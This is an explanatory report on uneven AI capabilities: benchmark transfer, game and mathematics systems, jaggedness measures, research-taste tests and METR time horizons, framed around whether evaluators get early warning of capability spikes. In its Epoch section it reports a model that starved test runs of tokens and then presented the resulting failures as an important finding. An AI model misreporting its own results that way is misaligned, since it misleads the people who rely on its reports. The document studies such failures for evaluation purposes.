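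Some of the gains carry over to related tests. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) used GRPO to train an agent on automatically generated cryptography exercises. The agent also improved on a multiple-choice cryptography test, although its training included no multiple-choice questions.

The clearest comparison of neighboring skills comes from the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), which gives scores for a security model with 8 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning:

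| Skill tested | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Threat analysis, first test | +5.8 |
| Threat analysis, second test | +9.7 |
| Security knowledge, first test | −2.4 |
| Security knowledge, second test | +0.5 |
| Combining facts from several texts, first test | +36.1 |
| Combining facts from several texts, second test | +45.1 |

An evaluator who treated security knowledge as the precursor to threat analysis would have seen no warning in these scores. But the model probably knew enough already, since it had scored 80.6% on the first knowledge test before reinforcement learning. It improved most at combining facts from several texts, a general skill that analysts also need. Some of that improvement may come from better answer formatting, as in the transfer experiments, but if the rest is real, the evaluator was tracking the wrong precursor.

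## Systems that beat experts in one checkable field

The largest capability spikes occur in fields where a machine can check work with very little computation. Programs that practiced a single board game surpassed the best human players in the 2010s, and AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

In mathematics, AI models mostly solved easier problems before harder ones, though sometimes only a day or two earlier. The skills that lagged furthest were those the checks don't measure, such as explaining a proof clearly. OpenAI's unreleased models produced many of the research results of 2026, but the company has disclosed little about how it trained them. So it is unclear whether the training targeted mathematics, or whether all the easier mathematical skills improved first.

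### Board games

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started with random moves and knew only the rules, but reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours.

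The rules serve as the verifier because they determine who has won. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability p(a) for each move a, along with a prediction v of the result. A search then tries out promising moves several turns ahead and produces better move probabilities, π(a). When the game ends, the rules supply the true result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces

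(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first term improves the network's predictions of who will win. The second trains it to favor the moves the search found, so the next search starts from a better network and finds better moves.

Self-play also keeps the difficulty matched to the program's skill as it improves, because a program that plays a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses. In the theory of GRPO, a task with a 50% success rate gives the strongest training signal.

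The method worked for three games, but each trained network could play only one of them well. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well.

Even within Go, AlphaGo Zero did not learn skills in the order that people do. Human beginners learn early to read ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Silver and colleagues reported in their 2017 paper that the program learned to read ladders only much later in its training. An evaluator who treated ladders as a precursor to strong play would have been misled, although the delay alone doesn't show that the program had already passed the best humans when it learned them.

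### AlphaProof

In mathematics, a proof checker can take the place of the rules. Lean is a programming language in which people write statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind used it to build AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. It works as follows:

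1. A language model translates problems from ordinary language into Lean. About a million problems became about 80 million formal statements. A mistranslated statement can still be a useful exercise, since it is still something to prove or disprove.
2. A second model looks at what remains to be proved and suggests a next step. Lean either carries out the step or returns an error.
3. A search like AlphaZero's explores many sequences of steps and spends most of its effort on the promising ones.
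4. If a sequence leaves nothing to prove, Lean accepts the proof. Training then makes the successful steps more likely.
5. For the hardest problems, the system generates a large number of variants of the problem and trains on those before it returns to the original.

The last step is a form of graded difficulty, since some variants are easier than the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems. Google DeepMind (2024) rated this result as equal to a silver medal, so the best contestants did better. AlphaProof needed days of computation, whereas contestants get nine hours.

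AlphaProof solved the contest's hardest problem but failed two easier ones, both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The order of difficulty was different for AlphaProof than for people, probably because combinatorics problems are awkward to express in Lean. Nature Asia (2025) also reports that the system's developers acknowledged limits on other kinds of difficult problems.

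### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses automatic feedback without training the language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system that keeps a population of computer programs, each representing a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better programs, a scorer rates the results, and the best become the starting point for further changes.

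Suppose the goal is to place 100 points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A scorer can run each program the language model writes and count the pairs. After thousands of rounds of selection, the best arrangement may be better than any a person has found. But the model is no better at geometry, because only the programs have improved. A record for 100 points also doesn't prove anything about larger numbers of points.

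AlphaEvolve can work on any problem with a suitable scorer, but people have to supply one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of its users, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. In the example, a carelessly written scorer might accept pairs that are almost, but not exactly, one unit apart.

### General models take over

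In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It had the same time limit as the contestants, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per problem, and said the method was not specific to the task. Scientific American also describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model.

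Google DeepMind also reached gold level. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* thought its system was built more specifically for the contest than OpenAI's.

Specialized models continued to appear. According to Willison (2025), the mathematics model DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold level on the same olympiad later that year and got a near-perfect score on the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. But a model no longer had to be specialized to compete. At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11, The Decoder reported. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's olympiad, according to AFP.

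### Research mathematics in 2026

Contest problems have known solutions, so the next test used problems that were unsolved or had unpublished solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI tried its model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged at least five of the model's proofs likely to be correct. It had also believed a sixth was correct, but that proof turned out to be wrong.

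In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. The problem dated from 1946. In August, the company published ten results in fields from group theory to cryptography. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten at about $2,000 in tokens.

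The September result cost much more. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that it can break down under a smooth outside force, with speeds that grow without limit. They finished the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to turn it into a Lean proof. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars.

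On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved, another 27% were solved in special cases, and 42% had a complete Lean proof. One of the computer-checked proofs places new limits on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one agent and a single prompt.

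Leech and colleagues estimate that this amounts to between 1 million and 20 million tokens per result. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion, at least 6,500 times as many. Two results from similar models can therefore be very different evidence of what a user could do with an ordinary budget.

The November result concerned the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices. The obvious method needs about n³. By 2024, researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models reached 2.258 in late September and 2.25 in early October, then proved on November 24 that no method can do better. Several mathematicians found their own proofs of the October result. On December 5, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's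 audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported that an independent rebuild of the Lean proof passed two separate checking programs.

### What developers have disclosed about training

| System | Source of feedback | How specialized it was |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Rules of the game | Separate network for each game |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Lean | Built for formal proofs |
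| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | A scorer for each problem | General language models inside a search system |
| OpenAI's olympiad model, 2025 | Not disclosed | General-purpose, according to OpenAI |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | Not given here | Specialized in mathematics |
| OpenAI's unit-distance model, May 2026 | Not disclosed | General-purpose, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI's internal models, September to November 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

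A general-purpose model may still have had a lot of training in mathematics. OpenAI said it had not trained the model that solved the Erdős problem specifically for mathematics or designed it to search through proof strategies, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. That rules out a system like AlphaProof, but the model may have practiced on millions of mathematics problems alongside programming and office work. If it did, the result could still come from targeted training.

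The company revealed even less about the models behind the autumn results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that without details of the training, nobody can tell how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. He thinks it might be a general advance or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data.

The Navier–Stokes dispute also involves training data. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had used OpenAI's models in his research. Quanta Magazine reports that he appeared to suggest OpenAI had benefited from this work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw his work, but can't rule out that anonymized data from his use of its products helped improve its models.

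### Whether easier mathematics came first

AI systems mastered mathematics over several years, in roughly the order people would expect. Leech and colleagues recall that every AI system struggled with simple school word problems five years ago. In September 2024, o1 scored 74.4% on the AIME. Olympiad gold followed ten months later, partial success on First Proof seven months after that, and the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Someone watching the easier tests would have had plenty of warning that AI systems would go on to solve harder problems.

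The warning was much shorter for individual problems. Before Navier–Stokes, nearly 100 OpenAI agents spent about 50 hours solving a version of the problem for fluids without friction, which OpenAI had included among its easier targets. The whole effort lasted about 88 hours, so the easier result came at most 38 hours before the harder one. OpenAI had started training the underlying model only on August 28, eight days before the Navier–Stokes proof. The agents solved the easier problem first, as expected, but an evaluator who tested models every few months would have seen both results at the same time.

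The friction-free result also helped produce the harder one. OpenAI gave the solution to the other agents and moved them over from other problems. An easier success can therefore shorten the time to the next one, so the rate of past progress is a poor guide to how much warning there will be.

A commenter in a July 2025 LessWrong discussion observed that publicly available models could not reliably write proofs even for hard problems they answered correctly. A human contestant usually finds the answer by working out most of the proof, but the models had learned to find answers without learning to justify them, as one would expect from training that rewards only the final answer.

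The October results also contain a possible exception. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the 372 in the release include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked highest. The model therefore had some success with at least 18% of the highest-ranked problems it tried, but with at most about 8% of the others. It may not have done better on harder problems, though, because the ranking probably reflects importance more than difficulty. OpenAI also says that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, and it may have put more resources into other famous problems as well.

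An unsolved problem's difficulty is also hard to judge. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to such problems. A model that solves one may not have skipped any easier steps.

Errors give some evidence about basic skills. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues point out are normal in research mathematics. Schoolchildren make sign errors too, but this one doesn't show that the model is bad at school algebra, because long proofs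 will contain elementary mistakes even if the elementary skill is nearly perfect. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance that the whole proof is right is only 37%.

The most useful evidence would be the same model's scores on easier mathematics before and after the training that led to these results. OpenAI said the Navier–Stokes model had done unusually well on its benchmarks, including mathematics, but gave no figures. The research results are a capability spike, but without those scores nobody outside the company can tell whether any component skill had lagged behind.

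### Skills that the checks ignore

A proof can pass every check in Lean and still be almost unreadable. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer explanations in future releases. Meanwhile, people have supplied some of the missing explanations. For example, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presents the October method for human readers.

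Recognizing what matters in a proof is another such skill. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication contains a result about how hard it is to tell whether all the items in a list are different. This settled a question from the 1970s, but according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. The model presumably would have given the result more prominence if it had recognized its importance.

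People also chose the problems. OpenAI's staff selected the 4,000 questions for the October release. For Navier–Stokes, they decided which versions to try, when to concentrate on one problem and which groups of agents should get the others' ideas. The central strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular solutions out of an infinite series of well-behaved layers. The remaining task was to make this work with a smooth outside force. OpenAI did not let the models choose for themselves, so none of this shows that they would choose badly.

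Mathematics students usually learn to explain simple proofs long before they solve an open problem, so these systems did acquire some skills in an unusual order. But a model can produce a valid Lean proof without good exposition or good taste in problems, as long as somebody else chooses the problem, so neither skill is a strict precursor. Clear writing would therefore have been the wrong early sign of research ability for an evaluator to use.

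### Why harmful tasks may be different

A record in mathematics requires only one success. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried in October, but the failures harmed nobody, and Lean or an expert could identify the correct proofs afterwards. Without such a check, a low success rate is much less useful. If a model writes 100 plans for a physical experiment and nine would work, someone who can't tell which ones would have to try about ten on average to find one that works.

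Slow checks limit training in the same way. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If checking each attempt took a week-long laboratory experiment, and a developer could run 100 at a time, the same training would take about 1,000 years. The developer could use simulations or expert ratings instead, but the model would then learn to do whatever they reward, even where they are wrong.

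Many serious harms also require several different skills, so an extreme improvement in one may make little difference. In a task with five independent steps that each succeed 10% of the time, making one step perfect raises the overall success rate only from 0.001% to 0.01%. But if the other four steps already succeed 90% of the time, the same improvement raises it from about 7% to 66%. A record in a single field is therefore most dangerous when the model was already good at the other skills the harm requires, and evaluators need to know how good it is at those skills before they can dismiss the record.

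The mathematical results have had little practical effect so far. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understand the ideas. The new matrix exponent describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices and doesn't make today's computers any faster.

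These differences may not be reliable. Some harmful tasks take little time or money to check, particularly in computer security, where a program can test in seconds whether an attack on a simulated machine worked. The obstacles in other fields may also be temporary. In a July 2025 post that Willison quotes, the mathematician Daniel Litt listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles to good mathematical research by AI. Fifteen months later, OpenAI released its 722 papers.

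AlphaProof needed Lean to check every step of its olympiad proofs, but a year later OpenAI's model wrote olympiad proofs in ordinary language, which no exact checker can score. OpenAI has not explained what feedback it used in training. If developers can train models on work this hard to check, capability spikes may be more likely in fields without a perfect verifier than the history of game programs suggests.

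## Skill profiles of general models

General models do many kinds of work, so researchers can compare the skills of a single model. These skills are uneven, but a model that leads in one field is usually near the front in others. In one leading model, the gap between mathematics and software engineering equaled about four months of general progress. No published profile establishes an out-of-order spike. The closest case is in AI research, where one model has chosen experiments more efficiently than human experts, although models are still worse than the experts at judging whether a result is noise.

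### The jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a working paper about an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The frontier in the paper is the uneven line between tasks where AI help improves people's work and tasks where it makes the work worse. Two tasks can fall on opposite sides of the line even if they belong to the same job and seem about equally hard.

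For the task on the near side, consultants had to come up with a product and plan its launch, in 18 subtasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. The task on the far side was a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4.

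These figures are out of date. Dell'Acqua and colleagues published the study in *Organization Science* in 2026, but the model predates the current wave of reinforcement learning. The researchers also designed the business case so that GPT-4 would fail, so the experiment shows that such tasks existed but not how common they were. It also measured people working with a model, some of whom presumably trusted a wrong answer they would not have reached alone.

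Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, returned to the subject in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) after trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He thinks jaggedness no longer consists of simple errors and is therefore harder to describe. In one trial, he asked the model to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but did not detect any of them itself. This is one user's impression, though more systematic tests have found similar gaps.

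### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on unevenness. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, start from the fact that a raw score of 80% may be brilliant on one test and poor on another. They therefore compare each score x with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of human scores on the same test:

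z = (x − μ)/σ

A z of 2 means that the model scored two standard deviations above the human mean. The next step is clipping, which replaces any z above a limit C with C, and any z below −C with −C. With C = 3, for example, a wildly superhuman score counts as 3 and can't swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across N tasks:

J = √[(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²]

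Here z̄ is the mean of the clipped scores. Any model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of 0.

The paper works through an example with two Google models, the AIME mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1):

| | AIME 2025, out of 15 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | 0 |
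| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. J fell because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles, where the older one had been weak.

This example doesn't show that Google's models are becoming less jagged. If the second test had been one on which both models scored −1.02, J would have risen by 0.15. J also has to fall as models approach the top of both tests, whatever is happening to their other skills. A perfect AIME score has a z of only 2.50 and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score has a z of 1.57, so a model with perfect scores on both would have a J of 0.47. The human baselines differ too, since people who take the AIME are much better at mathematics than the general public. Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and leave measuring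 real models to later research.

The contrast between mathematics and visual puzzles has since largely disappeared among the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzle test.

Even with many tasks, the index would be poor at detecting spikes. A model that matches the human mean on 19 tasks and reaches the clipping limit of 3 on the twentieth has a J of 0.65. A model that is slightly better than people on ten tasks (z = 0.65) and slightly worse on the other ten (z = −0.65) has the same J, even though it is only a bit uneven and the first model might have a dangerous skill. Clipping also hides any growth of the spike beyond the limit. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses detail, and they recommend looking at the whole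 profile as well. They also expect rising general ability to make dangerous spikes more likely.

They suggest that developers measure jaggedness at several stages of a model's development, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may increase it by pushing the model toward specific goals. A developer with saved versions of a model could check for such an increase by testing each version on the same broad set of tasks.

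### Why benchmark scores rise together

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A combined score is useful only if models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others. Statisticians call what the benchmark scores share a common factor.

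*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well models choose AI experiments, provides some evidence for a common factor. Its tasks are new and unpublished, so developers could not have trained on them, but when Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the results against Epoch's index, two straight lines, one for older models and one for newer ones, accounted for 95% of the variation. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because almost any two measures that improve over time will correlate, and two lines fit more easily than one. Still, an evaluator could have roughly predicted a model's *TasteVal* results from its general score on Epoch's index.

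The simplest way to separate the common part from the rest is to write a model's score in a domain as

domain score = g + s

where g is the model's general ability and s is its own deviation in that domain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, provides an example by calculating versions of Epoch's index for separate fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, which gives deviations of +4 and −2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. OpenAI's model was therefore ahead in general and behind in programming.

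Models' efficiency on TasteVal has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, or every 4.6 points on Epoch's index, which implies that the leading models have gained about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and its software engineering equals about four months of progress, assuming that the separate indexes use the same scale. Gaps of a point or two mean little, since sources can differ by that much on the same model. Lee gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, give it 166.

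In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 domains, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Two organizations using different tests have now found the same relative weakness in successive models, which suggests that it comes from OpenAI's training choices rather than from chance.

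### How a common factor leaves room for spikes

Large spikes are possible even when one factor explains nearly all the variation in scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose a list of models runs from GPT-4 to the latest releases, so general ability varies widely, with a standard deviation of 20 index points. Domain scores deviate from general ability with a standard deviation of 4 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so general ability accounts for 400/(400 + 16), or 96%, of the variation in domain scores.

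If the deviations follow a normal distribution, about one domain score in 44 will be at least 8 points above the model's general level, which is more than five months of progress at the recent rate. With 50 models and ten domains, there would be about 11 such scores. The common factor also explains much less of the variance when the list contains only models from the same few months. If their general ability has a standard deviation of just 3 points, it accounts for 9/(9 + 16), or 36%, of the variance. Domain scores can therefore correlate strongly across years of models even if some of the newest models are unexpectedly strong in particular domains.

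Skills may rise together because practice in one field helps with others, which would make it hard to raise one skill alone. But developers also tend to improve everything at once, with more pretraining, more computing power and training tasks from many fields, so scores would rise together even if each field depended entirely on its own tasks. In that case, a developer could raise one skill alone by concentrating on it. In the controlled experiments, mathematics improved after almost any training, while performance on logic puzzles improved only with training on such puzzles. Benchmark scores for released models can't be used to separate the two explanations, because pretraining, computing power and training tasks all change from one release to the next.

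### Choosing experiments better than experts

TasteVal tests experimental research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn describe as the ability to decide which experiments to run on a given problem and what to conclude from them. People usually consider this an advanced skill. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight tasks from AI development, such as choosing pretraining data and training a model to predict human preferences. The model being tested only describes experiments and reads the results. The same separate agent writes and runs the code for every model, so programming skill should matter less. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

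The researchers also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert used 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model used 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task from everyone's score barely changed the result.

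The improvement was also faster than expected from general progress. Up to December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on Epoch's index. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6 points. A ten-point rise on the index therefore corresponded to a 1.6-fold improvement in the earlier period and a 4.5-fold improvement in the later one. A forecast based on the earlier relationship would have greatly underestimated the improvement in this skill, even though the order of the models still largely followed the index.

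Whether this is a capability spike depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of each model's final result with the expert's, regardless of the time taken. The ratio between the two has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration, even though models have become much quicker at reaching a good result. It is also unclear whether anybody trained for the skill. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that it may so far be a by-product of general progress, in which case it might not have been predictable from a list of a developer's training tasks.

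The test is also easier than real research. Someone else has chosen the problem, each attempt gets a reliable score, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts did not attempt this version. Originality also played little part in the test. None of 540 model submissions contained a component missing from the existing literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

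### Work that did not meet Epoch AI's standard

Epoch AI's staff got a much less flattering result when they tested six models on 11 tasks from their own work in October 2026. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and the staff graded the output by hand against the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The staff would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

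The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 put too much into a chart, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style.

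The November round included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met the standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index. A top score on the index therefore did not mean a model could do this work unaided.

TasteVal and Epoch's hand grading conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. TasteVal gives the model a fixed problem and a quick score after each attempt, and counts only the final score. Epoch's graders also consider whether the experiment made sense and whether the write-up would mislead a reader, and no automatic check would have caught GPT-6 Astra's error. Models are strongest where feedback is quick and exact, which fits the theory of verifiable rewards. This is weak evidence for the theory, though, because people also do better with clear targets.

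A third test, Anthropic's TASTE, covers deciding what is worth studying, which TasteVal leaves out. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The preferences are opinions, and nobody carried out the research to check them. If they are roughly right, models were worse at choosing problems than at choosing experiments for a given problem.

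### Looking for a hard skill ahead of its precursors

Most of this evidence fits the expected order, in which models can do the parts of a task before they can do the whole. Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, reports on a test in which agents must take a research idea all the way to working code and a written report. The best agent often completed 60 to 70% of the steps but finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly. An agent with a 65% chance of completing each of eight independent steps would complete all eight about 3% of the time. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models could suggest promising research directions before they could turn them into workable experiments. Making a basic chart was the only task that Hong and colleagues dropped because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably.

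GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a computer security test, but OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% in a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use. This looks like an exception because people learn to fill in online forms long before they learn to attack software. But a model can write an attack using text commands, without handling windows and buttons, so it doesn't need to learn to fill in forms first. The two percentages also aren't on a common scale, a problem that z-scores are meant to solve.

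TasteVal offers a better candidate, because judging whether a result is real seems to be part of choosing experiments well. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Science students learn early to repeat measurements, so this looks like a case of an advanced skill arriving before a basic one. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own failed runs at Epoch looks like a related weakness.

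This candidate has several problems. The paper's example of carelessness is Fable 5.1, whose multiplier was 1.68 with an interval of 0.76 to 3.81, so it may not have beaten the experts. Opus 5.5 did beat them, but Jaffe and Sherburn don't separately describe how it handled noise. They designed the tasks to have little noise in the scoring, so a model could do well without much skill at judging noise. They also did not score this skill or trace it from older models to newer ones, so it may have improved a great deal before Fable 5.1 and still be below the experts' level.

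Jaffe and Sherburn did measure another possible precursor over time, the ability to predict how an experiment will turn out, which lets a researcher skip the experiment and save the computing time. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. On their measure of error, repeating the previous score gives 0.608, and unavoidable randomness keeps the error from falling below about 0.211. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and models have now closed half of the gap between those two figures. On the current trend, they won't have closed 90% of it until 2030. Meanwhile, the compute multiplier went from doubling every 14 months to doubling every three months.

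The precursor skill improved steadily while the target skill suddenly accelerated. This is not an out-of-order spike, in which the precursor would have stayed flat, but it is close to what an evaluator would fear. Prediction is also not essential, since a model that can't predict a result can run the experiment instead. No experts took the prediction test, so models that have closed only half the gap may already be better at it than people are.

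Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. They could use those runs to count how often each model repeated an experiment before relying on a result, then make the scoring noisier and run the tasks again. If Opus 5.5 lost its lead, its advantage would have depended on tasks that didn't require the missing skill. If it kept its lead but was no better than 2025 models at judging noise, that would be good evidence of an out-of-order spike.

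## Time horizons by domain

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a task length, which lets researchers compare fields and years that have no test in common. In 2025, horizons in software and mathematics were 40 to 100 times as long as those for operating a computer through its screen, but all three were growing at similar rates. Because growth was similar, the gap in level doesn't indicate a capability spike. Computer security is a better candidate, because two models in spring 2026 rose above a trend that was already steep. Both also scored close to the maximum, so the tests could not measure how large the jump was.

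### How METR estimates a horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the method in March 2025. Its main test now has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task. The task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
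2. The model makes six attempts at each task. Only success counts, not the model's speed.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

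If a model passes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks, its log-odds of success are about +1.2 and −1.2. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so the log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling, which is close to the average on METR's tasks. They reach zero, or even odds, after two doublings, so the 50% horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

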